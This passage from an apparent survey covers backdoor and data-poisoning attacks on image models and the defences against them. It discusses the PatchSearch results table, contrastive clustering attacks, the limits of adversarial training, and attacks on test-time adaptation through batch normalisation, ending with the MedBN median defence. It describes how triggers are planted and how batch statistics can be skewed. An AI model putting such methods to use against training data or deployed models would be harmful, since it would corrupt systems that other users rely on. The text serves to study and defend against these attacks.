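| Clean data | 70.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 70.6 | 46.9 | 34.5 |
| Poisoned data with i-CutMix | 75.6 | 72.2 | 4.9 |
| PatchSearch | 70.2 | 64.5 | 0.8 |
| PatchSearch with i-CutMix | 75.2 | 74.2 | 0.4 |

PatchSearch found 98.8% of the poisoned images. About half of the images it removed were clean, but that was a small loss in a collection of 127,000. Fine-tuning the whole encoder on clean labelled data was less effective, reducing the number of images misclassified as the target from 1,709 to 686.

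PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the image. A pattern spread over the whole image, like that of Li and colleagues, violates this assumption. PatchSearch can also miss weak attacks. The backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained with MoCoV2 was too weak for it to detect, so Tejankar and colleagues used the dataset cleaned with the help of a more vulnerable encoder.

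By 2026, researchers had extended these attacks to new kinds of unlabelled learning but had not found a general defence. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attacked models that group images without labelled data at any stage. Distillation on a small clean set recovered much of the models' performance but did not fully remove the backdoor. In their review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) describe existing defences as largely heuristic and often ineffective against attackers who adapt to them.

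### Adversarial training addresses a different threat

Adversarial training assumes that the training data is sound. If a poisoner has labelled twos as nines, adversarial training will make the network give that wrong answer more reliably.

Adversarial training might help against poison made of small perturbations. If the perturbation budget used in training is at least as large as the poisoner's, the original clean image is among the perturbed versions that the model must classify correctly. But BrainWash's smaller limit, 26/255, is three times the usual budget, and training at that level would probably reduce accuracy substantially. Hu and Duan suggest combining adversarial training with their defences, but note that it generally has no formal guarantees against poisoning.

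Backdoor patches replace a small part of the image with arbitrary colours, so they fall outside the usual threat model, which allows only slight changes to each pixel. Saha and colleagues argue, without testing it, that adversarial training is hard to apply to backdoors because the attacker plants the weakness in the model instead of optimising the test image.

Adversarial contrastive learning could make a backdoor stronger. Li and colleagues suggest that an encoder is robust because it gives similar features to different versions of an image, and that this same property ties a trigger to a category. Methods such as RoCL and ACL reinforce that property. An experiment with a poisoned dataset could test whether they also reinforce backdoors.

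### When a deployed model learns from its users' inputs

Test-time adaptation lets a deployed model keep learning from the unlabelled inputs it receives, so it can adjust when, for example, fog makes a camera's images unlike those in its training data. Every test input is therefore also training data.

An ordinary classifier handles each image separately, but a model that adapts at test time uses the whole batch to adjust itself before it answers, so an attacker's images can harm other people's results. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports that malicious images making up 5% of a batch (ten in a batch of 200, for example) could make the model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer for a different, unaltered image. The success rate exceeded 92% on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with distortions such as blur and noise.

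The damage can spread to other images through batch normalisation, because many adapting models compute its mean and standard deviation from the current batch. Suppose 19 users' images each produce a value of 1 and an attacker's image produces 41. The mean rises from 1 to 3, so the 19 ordinary values fall below average and every later layer receives different inputs.

Adversarial training does not directly protect against this attack, because it makes predictions stable when the image changes, and this attack changes the model instead of the victim's image. Adversarial training might help indirectly by limiting how far a malicious image can move the network's internal values.

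*MedBN* (2024) proposes a more direct defence, which uses the batch median instead of the mean. In the example, the median stays at 1 whatever value the attacker's image produces. The paper mainly considers a very strong attacker, who knows the model, the adaptation method, the defence, and the other images in the batch and their labels. This attacker could still shift the median a little by placing several malicious values on the same side of it, and could control it completely by supplying more than half the batch.
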